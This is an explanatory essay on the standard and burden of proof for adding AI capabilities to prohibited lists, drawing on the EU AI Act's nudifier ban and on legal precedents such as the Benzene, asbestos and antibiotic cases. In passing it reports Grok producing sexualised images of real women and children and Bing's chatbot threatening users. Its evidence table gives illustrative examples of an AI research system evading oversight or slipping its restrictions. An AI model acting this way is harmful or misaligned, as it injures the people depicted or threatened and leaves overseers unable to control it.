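# What burden of proof should move an AI capability onto a prohibited list

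## Prohibited lists and what it means to prove a case for a ban

A prohibited list is a legal list of AI uses, systems or capabilities that are banned outright, whatever safeguards a developer offers. Listing means adding an item to it. The main example is Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers nine practices by the European Commission's count. They include social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse for it), inferring emotions at work and in schools, and mass scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth item, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

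Adding a tenth item to the prohibited list requires reasons, but people disagree about how strong they must be and who must supply them. Much depends on what a ban adds to the rules that would apply anyway. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as product safety law at heart, which treats AI systems much as older rules treat toys or cars, with stricter duties for riskier products. The "high-risk" class, just below the banned practices, includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. From December 2027, the makers of stand-alone systems like these will have to assess and reduce risks, keep logs, document the system and arrange human oversight before they sell it. Makers who meet these requirements may sell their systems, but no amount of compliance work makes a prohibited practice legal.

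The penalties differ too. The text of Article 99, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For most other breaches by companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, most systems that escape a ban through one of its exceptions fall into the high-risk class. The realistic alternative to a ban is therefore often heavy regulation, so a full case for prohibiting a capability must show both that it can do serious harm and that ordinary regulatory duties would not contain that harm.

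### Uses, systems and capabilities

An item on a list can name a use, a type of system or a capability. A ban on a use is the narrowest. Article 5 forbids police to identify people by face in real time in public places, with exceptions such as the search for abduction victims, but a company may still build and sell the software. A ban on a type of system also forbids its sale. Article 5 bans emotion recognition software in this way, though only for some purposes. A call centre may not buy software that tracks its workers' anger, while a clinic may use similar software in therapy.

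A capability is what a system can do, whoever runs it and for whatever reason. Capabilities are the hardest thing to list because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. A model that can draw a realistic human body can illustrate a medical textbook or make a fake nude of a classmate. The new item on sexual images shows how legislators handled this problem. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it by selling a system that lacks adequate safeguards if its design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A general image generator with adequate safeguards therefore stays legal. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* also makes this point. Strictly, the second condition departs from the idea of a ban that no safeguard can lift, but without it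 the item would probably have banned most image generators on the market.

Capabilities are also harder to detect than uses. People can observe how a product is used, and its seller usually advertises what it is for. A capability may go unnoticed until someone tests for it, and it may surprise even the developer, because general training produces abilities that nobody planned. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the American legislators Sanders and Casar, would nonetheless ban systems based on capability, outlawing any that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

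### Two cases

Generators of non-consensual sexual images, often called nudifiers, do frequent and visible harm. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs. The New York Times reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images to an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children, as Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Neither figure establishes how many of the adults had consented, but the large number of requests to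 alter photographs of real people leaves little doubt that many had not.

Dedicated websites do the same thing. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten or so largest drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and concluded that deepfake pornography depicts, or is associated with, about one in six of the women. They use "associated" broadly. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members had a page that placed a nudifier link beside their portrait or biography, and many of the other hits were search records whose content may have disappeared or may never have existed.

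The other case is AI that automates AI research by devising, running and interpreting the experiments used to develop more capable systems. The fear is that each generation would speed up development of the next until people could no longer check or control the result. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. The feared harm is about as large as a harm can be, but it has not happened. Automated research is also clearly dual-use, since largely the same skills would make an AI system more capable, make one safer or find a new drug.

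### Harm, hazard and risk

Writers on AI often use these terms interchangeably, which hides a good part of the disagreement. Harm is injury that someone suffers. The EU AI Act's preamble counts harm as material or immaterial, "including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm", so a woman who is humiliated when colleagues share a fake nude of her has been harmed even if she loses no money. Demonstrated harm is injury that has already happened and that investigators can trace to the AI use in question.

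A hazard is a way of causing harm, whether or not it has caused any, so a finished nudifier that isn't yet online is a hazard. A hazard is plausible if evidence or sound reasoning supports it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A near-certain stream of serious individual injuries and a small chance of an enormous loss can be equal risks by this measure, but the evidence for them is very different. Analysts can count the injuries from nudifiers, while for automated research they have to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and informed people differ widely on the probability.

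Only some items on the EU list include a harm test. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply only where the practice causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to cause it, so an authority has to show this each time it enforces them. The ban on scraping faces has no such condition, because legislators judged when they wrote the list that the practice violates fundamental rights by its nature.

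### Who must persuade, who must produce evidence, and how strong it must be

"The burden of proof" in everyday speech covers three separate things, and lawyers have a name for each.

- The burden of proof, in the strict sense, is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and to lose if the evidence falls short. Whoever carries it loses a tie.
- The burden of production is the narrower duty to put evidence on the table at all.
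- The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be.

In criminal law, the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. A defendant who pleads self-defence has to point to some evidence of it. The prosecution must then disprove the plea beyond reasonable doubt.

That arrangement matters for AI because developers hold most of the evidence. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten nudifier sites with a photorealistic AI-generated face because they would not upload a real person's photograph without consent. No site rejected the image on content grounds, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The EU ban, however, protects identifiable real people who have not consented, and a test with a synthetic face cannot show how a site would treat one of them. The sites' visible precaution was mostly a checkbox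 or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need to see fully how these services process uploads, or have a legal way to test them with real photographs that people have donated. A law could meet that need by making developers hand over test results while leaving the regulator to prove the case for a ban. People who call for "shifting the burden to industry" sometimes mean only this, and sometimes make the far heavier demand that a developer who fails to prove safety may not proceed.

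Anglo-American law uses several standards of proof. In ordinary civil cases, a claim must be shown to be more likely true than not. Some graver matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital, require "clear and convincing" evidence. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts decline to express as a number but commentators often place around 90% or higher. At the low end, a police officer in the United States needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, and some child-protection proceedings open on "some credible evidence" because a child may be in immediate danger. The weaker standards tend to apply to short, limited interventions, which is relevant to whether regulators should be able to impose temporary bans.

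A legislature doesn't have to meet a burden or standard of proof to ban an AI capability. The European Parliament approved the nudifier ban, within a larger package, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and no member had to find any fact to any standard. Burdens and standards bind in the strict sense only when a statute gives an agency the listing decision or a court reviews it. Legislators can still use them to state in advance what evidence would change their vote.

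### A ladder of evidence

The standard of proof concerns how convincing the evidence must be. Evidence also differs in kind, and the kinds can be roughly ranked from speculation (lowest) to measured injury (highest).

| Kind of evidence | Sexual image generators | AI that automates AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation: someone imagines a harm | "People will misuse image models" | "AI might run out of control" |
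| Worked-out causal path: each step from the AI to the injury, with reasons for each | A user uploads a classmate's photograph, the tool undresses her, the picture spreads through the school | Systems improve their successors faster than people can check them, and a flaw in the systems' goals survives each round |
| Laboratory demonstration: a test shows that a step can happen | Eight of ten sites start undressing a test image | A system completes research tasks unaided, or evades oversight in a controlled trial |
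| Near miss: events begin along the path and stop short | A moderator deletes a fake nude before anyone else sees it | A research system slips its restrictions and staff shut it down in time |
| Measured injury: investigators document victims and trace the cause | Victims come forward and analysts count the images | None, since the feared harm has not happened |

Only the website test and the image counts in the table come from the research described above; the other examples are illustrative. A higher rung does not always mean a stronger case. A causal path in which every step rests on well-tested science can be more persuasive than an injury with a doubtful cause. It also matters which claim the evidence supports. A laboratory test that shows an AI system completing a research task is good evidence about one early step but provides very little evidence about whether the later steps would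 follow. Near misses have a similar weakness, because somebody has to judge how much of the path to disaster the incident shared.

### What happens when nobody knows

Every legal system needs a default for cases in which the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. One option is to permit AI unless it is listed, which is broadly the EU's approach. Smuha explains that systems outside the AI Act's regulated categories face no new requirements, and the Commission says the vast majority of systems in use fall outside them. The other option is to forbid AI unless it is approved. Sanders and Casar's bill would do this for advanced systems by pausing development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.

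The default determines which side loses when nobody has good evidence, so it alone may decide the outcome for a new and poorly understood capability. It does not determine how strict the system is overall, because an approval scheme with an easy test could allow more capabilities than a permissive regime whose regulator prohibits them on slight evidence.

Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal trials, seems too much to require for a listing. That standard is usually justified by the grave injustice a wrongful conviction does to the person accused of a past act. A listing accuses nobody and governs what everyone may do from a future date. Makers of image generators, for example, had until 2 December 2026 to bring their systems into line. A legislature can also repeal a listing that turns out to be wrong. But a listing restricts many people who would have done no harm, and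 repeal is harder in practice because evidence that a banned system was safe may stop arriving once developers stop work on it. The comparison with a trial fits better later, when an authority tries to fine a particular company for breaking the ban.

Waiting also allows harm. Shultz and colleagues complain that the EU's older rules on sexual deepfakes apply only after the harm is done and leave victims to find and report the images themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave much the same reason for the ban in the press release *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, saying that taking content down after the damage is "not nearly enough".

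Four views compete over what a listing should require:

- Harm must be shown first: a regulator may list something only after documenting injury and tracing it to the AI use in question.
- A well-founded hazard is enough: a credible path to serious harm justifies a ban before anyone is hurt.
- Developers must prove safety: the ban stands until the developer makes the case for lifting it.
- The proof required falls as the possible loss grows: a small chance of a vast disaster can justify a ban that the same chance of a minor injury could not.

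All four views would probably put nudifiers on the prohibited list, since the injuries are well documented and there is little to say in the sites' defence. They disagree about automated AI research. Requiring demonstrated harm rules out a ban for now, while requiring developers to prove safety would impose one immediately. Under the other two views, the answer depends on how well the causal path to disaster holds up and how probable one thinks the disaster is.

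## The view that harm must be shown first

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the best-known defender of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build and sell new things without asking for approval first. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* (2025), he calls this "freedom as applied to technological innovation". He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before harm is scientifically certain. He describes that principle as a "mother, may I" approach to policy.

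Defenders of this view usually accept some bans before anyone is hurt, though taken strictly it would let a regulator ban only what has already injured people. *The high price of regulating AI*, a 2025 press article that the R Street Institute reposted, sums up Thierer's position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* gives a similar rule, under which innovation continues unless someone makes a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm.

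In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) write that restrictions based on "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones" need a stronger justification, but they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. The view therefore has a strict version, which requires past injury, and a moderate version, which requires the regulator to supply strong evidence of danger.

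### The arguments for waiting

One argument is that people are bad at predicting what a new technology will do. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson writes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification" more often than not, and he cites Thierer's earlier complaint about policy driven by hypothetical worst cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that published probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to calculate them. These estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the many crashes that have already happened, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules are fully known.

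Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic misalignment (an AI system disastrously pursuing goals its makers did not intend) "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Waiting was reasonable in that case because the astronomers had seven years and observing the asteroid for longer did not make an impact more likely. With AI, nobody knows whether the evidence will arrive before the harm does, and the lack of a grounded probability is no reason to think the probability is low.

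Bans also prevent benefits. Officials have more reason to fear permitting a harmful product than banning a useful one, because people injured by a product can complain and sue, while patients whom a banned drug would have saved never find out. In September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, opposed the American bill to ban superintelligence partly on the ground that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative". This comparison is somewhat uneven, because the bill targets future systems, whose benefits are also predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor are more even-handed, arguing that nobody can reliably quantify either the risks or the forgone benefits.

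A third argument is that the law already punishes most harmful acts, including fraud, whatever tool the offender uses. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Thierer's programme as enforcing existing laws and encouraging industry to regulate itself through "soft law", meaning guidance and standards that courts cannot enforce. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, wants legislators to ask where a risk attaches and whether their remedy targets that point. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a bill that a US senator proposed in 1995 in response to the Oklahoma City bombing. It would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

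This works well when the police can find the wrongdoer and a law covers what he did. But for automated AI research, it is hard to say what the offence would be, because the feared disaster could happen without anyone breaking a law.

Defenders of the view also worry that established companies might use a power to ban on suspicion to keep out rivals, and that governments might use it to control information. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licences for powerful models, or bans on models whose trained parameters anyone can download, would concentrate the market in a few firms, and that a flaw in one widely used model would then affect every product built on it. As an example of government overreach, they recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later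 officials rolled those restrictions back, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* reports that unpredictable regulation discourages investment, especially among smaller companies. That is a good reason to avoid loosely worded bans, but a company also faces uncertainty if it must wait for a court to decide whether its product was unlawful. A short, precise prohibited list might suit that company better.

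The most widely appealing argument is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Evidence helps because people who disagree about the future can still examine the same facts. If an official needed only to imagine a path to disaster, almost any technology would qualify for a ban. This is a strong reason to demand evidence that outsiders can check. Such evidence could be an injury, but it could also be a laboratory result that other researchers can reproduce, so the argument supports the moderate version of the view over the strict one.

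### The Benzene case

The moderate version is well developed in American law on toxic substances. In the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Benzene is a chemical used in petrol and solvents. Studies had shown that workers who breathed a lot of it were more likely to develop leukaemia, but there was little evidence about its effect at the existing legal limit of 10 parts per million.

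In 1978, OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Under its general policy for substances that cause cancer, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 was dangerous. An industry witness calculated that current exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate and cited a study that had found seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 people over 25 years, although those people had breathed higher concentrations.

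The Court struck the rule down without a majority opinion. Four of the nine justices held that, before issuing a rule, OSHA had to find a "significant" risk that the rule would remove or reduce. Three of the four also placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed such a risk. They wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to act on a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

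The standard of proof here applies to the existence of the risk. A regulator who shows that a vapour probably kills one worker in a thousand has met the burden, even though any particular worker will very likely be unharmed. The same three justices wrote that OSHA need not wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty, and that it could lean towards overprotection as long as reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions. Justice Stevens, who wrote their opinion, knew that a mistake could kill someone. He told a lawyer at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," a remark quoted at the start of the law review note *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*.

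A regulator working under this rule could in principle ban automated AI research before any disaster, but would struggle to do so in practice. Scientists can estimate the effects of a smaller dose of benzene by studying workers who breathed a great deal of it, whereas no population has been exposed to a milder form of runaway AI research. The moderate version could therefore block a ban on the most feared capabilities almost as firmly as the strict one. A legislature could place the burden differently. The three justices were interpreting one statute, and they noted that in some other laws on toxic substances Congress had put the burden on opponents of a regulation.

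### The asbestos ban

Even ample evidence of harm may not justify a ban if the law also requires proof that no milder measure would work. Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later were given less weight, and would cost roughly $450–800 million.

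The statute behind the rule, the Toxic Substances Control Act, told the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected that the EPA had compared the ban only with no further regulation. The judges said the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked out the costs and benefits of each, including warning labels and stricter workplace controls, before turning to a ban.

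The court also faulted the EPA for refusing to weigh the dangers of substitutes. Cars designed for asbestos brakes might stop less well with other kinds, and the EPA's own estimates suggested that making the likely substitutes for asbestos pipe could cause about as many cancers. Some of the bans were also very expensive, such as the one on asbestos pipe, which would save about three lives at $43–76 million each.

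That price partly reflected the EPA's decision to count only lives saved over 13 years. The agency described the rest as "unquantified benefits", which the court would not accept as a justification for almost any cost. But asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure, so a 13-year window omits many of the deaths a ban would prevent. The judges themselves noted that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the window closed. The rule survived only for new uses and for products that nobody was making in the United States or importing when the EPA issued it.

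Rothschild (2024) writes that the Act was long considered a dead letter after this defeat because the EPA stopped trying to use it to prohibit chemicals. Congress amended the Act in 2016, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The EPA must still consider costs when it chooses a remedy, and a court must still set the rule aside if it is not supported by "substantial evidence". This means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which can be less than "more likely than not".

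In March 2024, the EPA banned ongoing uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the ban covers certain gaskets, replacement brakes and the asbestos filters used in making chlorine, with phase-out periods of months to years. It does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The EPA considered reopening the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea that July.

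The ban remains in force. The Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the 1989 rule, dismissed every challenge to the new one in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (19 November 2026). No challenger had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own that the court could remedy, so the court did not decide whether the EPA's evidence was good enough.

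Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had thrown out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, reports that the court found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence, although an EPA evaluation in 2020 had found unreasonable health risks in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses. The 2016 amendment therefore removed one obstacle to a ban, but the requirement for substantial evidence remained a serious one. An AI law that copied the original Act would be even harder to use, since the regulator would have to show that labels, monitoring and mandatory safeguards would not be enough.

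### Harm that is slow or hard to trace

Asbestos also shows the main difficulty with waiting for injury. By the time the deaths have built up, many more people have breathed the fibres, and a ban can't help them. AI can do slow damage too. If a hiring tool wrongly marks down older applicants, thousands of people may lose interviews without learning why, and even a statistician with the records may struggle to separate the tool's effect from the employer's own prejudice.

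Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, then entrenched discrimination, the erosion of social trust and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophes that dominate the debate. Yet these harms are among the hardest to attribute to a particular AI system. A strict rule requiring demonstrated harm would tend to keep the capabilities that cause them off the prohibited list, which is another reason to prefer the moderate version.

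Defenders of the view can reply that liability gives companies a reason to be careful without a ban, because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. But a claimant must usually prove an injury and its cause, which the regulator could not do either. In the 2026 asbestos case, a firefighters' union that wanted a wider ban cited data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the general rate. Gelman reports that the court dismissed the union's claim of increased risk as conjecture, and adds that workers' compensation likewise pays for disease and not for the risk of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uncertainty about causation limits liability as a remedy for AI, and that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage useful development. Liability is much better suited to a case in which a medical chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice and the conversation is on record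 than to many small harms with several causes.

Monitoring is a better answer because it can produce the evidence the view requires. In the Benzene case, three justices suggested that OSHA could require medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit, and tighten the limit if the results showed it was too lax. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend mandatory reporting of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news reports and so reflects what journalists notice. But a duty to report would have to be imposed before anyone has proved harm, and it puts a burden of production on developers. If someone demands evidence before a ban and also opposes duties to disclose that evidence, most bans become impossible to justify.

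The last reply is that governments can act quickly once harm appears. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs such as automatic pauses in trading. The damage was visible at once, the exchanges had records, and the market survived. Kapoor and Narayanan would prepare for harder cases through what they call resilience, which includes finding and fixing software flaws early and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they admit that the government's record on such preparation has been "underwhelming", so a country that waits for harm may be unprepared when it comes. A quick response also helps only if people are still able to respond after the first disaster, and those who want to ban automated AI research doubt that they would be.

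## The view that a well-founded hazard is enough

Governments often ban things before anyone can show an injury, and they usually justify this with the precautionary principle. The principle has many versions, with quite different requirements.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. It says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes only one excuse for delay. A government can still decline to act because the threat seems small or the remedy too expensive.

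A stronger version came out of a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists there agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Their statement does not require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever promotes the activity. But someone can hold that a well-founded hazard justifies a ban and still expect the regulator to prove the hazard.

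The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) falls between the two. Under it, officials should identify the possible harm, obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, and establish how uncertain that evaluation is before they act. Any measure should be proportionate to their chosen level of protection, consistent with measures in similar cases, and open to review as evidence arrives. They should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They should not use a lack of proof of cause and effect to justify inaction, and they should take account of minority views held by credible scientists. Considering minority views would matter for AI, where experts disagree widely about the largest risks.

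The European Commission is cautious about outright bans. A total ban may be disproportionate to a potential risk, although sometimes it is the only possible response. Measures are also provisional, lasting as long as the evidence remains inadequate and the risk remains too high for society to accept. Their duration therefore depends on research rather than a fixed date, and if the research never happens, a provisional ban can become permanent by default. A ban on automated AI research could easily end that way unless the law allowed controlled experiments.

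### The antibiotic ban

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make their animals grow faster. From the 1970s, many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass that resistance to people, leaving doctors without drugs they needed. In December 1998, the Council of the EU banned four of these additives and left four others on the market. At the time, nobody had proved a link between the additives and resistance in humans, according to the court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

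One of the four was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Denmark had already banned it after a warning from its veterinary laboratory, although the laboratory conceded that the threat was not acute, since Danish doctors did not yet use the related human drugs. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as further evidence of transfer. The committee replied that this added nothing new, but the Council banned the drug.

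Pfizer and Alpharma, which each made one of the four banned antibiotics, sued. In 1999, a judge refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, he reasoned that nobody could rule out a rise in resistance and that the consequences would be very serious.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The judges held that EU institutions did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" of whether the risk was real or how serious it would be, because a principle meant to prevent harm would be pointless if officials had to wait for the harm. They cited three studies that supported a link and noted that resistance, once it spreads, is "virtually irreversible". The Council could also overrule its scientific advisers if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. In the court's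 view, scientists can estimate a risk, but only politically accountable people should decide how much of it a society should accept.

The court did, however, rule out preventive measures based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody had scientifically verified. It required some probability of harm and rejected "zero risk" as a target.

This judgment is narrow, because the judges asked only whether the Council had made an obvious mistake and did not decide whether virginiamycin was dangerous. The Council also had laboratory evidence for several steps on the path to harm, and the main unknown was how much resistance reached people. For automated AI research, laboratory tests cover only the early steps on the path to harm. A court applying the Pfizer test might well uphold a ban on such research, but the regulator would find the ban harder to justify than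 the Council did.

Alpharma's case may be the more useful one for AI. The Council banned its product, bacitracin zinc, without asking the scientific committee about it, because research suggested that the risk of transfer was highest in the drug's class. The court accepted this. A regulator who lists an AI capability would need similar latitude, since developers release models faster than anyone could assess each one.

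The Council had described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research. The EU never lifted it, and in 2006 it banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters.

### Leaded petrol

American judges had accepted danger as grounds for regulation a quarter of a century earlier, in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to make engines run better. In 1973, the EPA ordered them to cut the lead in stages over five years. The manufacturers of the lead additives accepted that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air, and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But they disputed whether lead from exhaust fumes was endangering anyone, because people also take in lead from food and old paint.

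The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. They won at first. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a panel of the court wanted factual evidence that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to much of the population.

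The full court reversed the panel's decision five to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it, so danger does not require actual injury. The harm did not have to be probable either, since a small chance of a severe injury can also be a danger. Officials could reason from incomplete data, trends and theoretical projections, but could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

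Wright also explained why better proof was unavailable. The feared effects might take a lifetime of exposure to appear, and emissions had been at their current level for no more than 20 years. Everyone breathed the air, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People took in lead from several sources, and researchers could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses. The slower harms of AI raise the same difficulty, because it is hard to find a comparable population that has not been exposed to AI.

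The decision is weaker support for a prohibited list than it first appears, because the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction, not a ban. To prohibit an additive, the agency would have had to find that the likely replacement was less dangerous. The D.C. Circuit also read another part of the same Act as letting the EPA list a pollutant for national air-quality standards only if the pollutant had an actual adverse effect. The judges thought this stricter requirement reasonable because listing forced every state into an expensive programme of controls. Congress had required stronger evidence for actions with heavier consequences, and banning an AI capability would have heavy consequences. In its Benzene decision four years later, the Supreme Court also required more of the regulator, under a different statute.

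### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army was known to have used them in battle. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The threat was close, because the American military had been developing lasers that could damage eyes and a Chinese company was marketing a portable one. From 1989, the International Committee of the Red Cross had brought together doctors and weapons experts to work out what such weapons would do. More than 100 states have since joined the protocol.

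This is good evidence that states can act on a hazard alone, but the hazard was unusually well understood. Doctors already knew what a laser does to a retina, so states could predict the harm without evidence from a war. The ban also required armies to give up little. They kept their laser rangefinders and targeting devices. The protocol does not cover blindness that these cause incidentally, and it does not forbid research or production.

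A ban on AI systems built to help people make biological weapons might follow this model, because the danger is known and the ban could be defined narrowly by a system's purpose. Automated AI research fits the model badly because people dispute how it would cause harm, its commercial value is enormous, and few developers would say they were designing a system to escape control.

### Who produces the evidence about AI

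In AI policy, much of the argument for acting on hazards is about the quality of the evidence that regulators would otherwise wait for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to several calls for lawmakers to wait for stronger evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made one of these calls in 2024, when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers made another, asking for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies.

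Casper and colleagues agree that evidence matters, but they argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, so they find a model's openly hostile statements about a group sooner than its subtler associations. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers had taken those successes as a reason to discount warnings.

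Their sharpest point is about industry's role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that were not disclosed in the researchers' article, although a general note about unlisted affiliations was added later. They compare today's demands for proof with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for decades tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

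The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a tactic, but not that the demand is wrong in a particular case. It also draws on disputes in which the warnings turned out to be right, and someone who looked only at false alarms could argue the opposite. The evidence against tobacco was already substantial by 1965, whereas the evidence that automated AI research would end in disaster is thin, regardless of who is asking for more.

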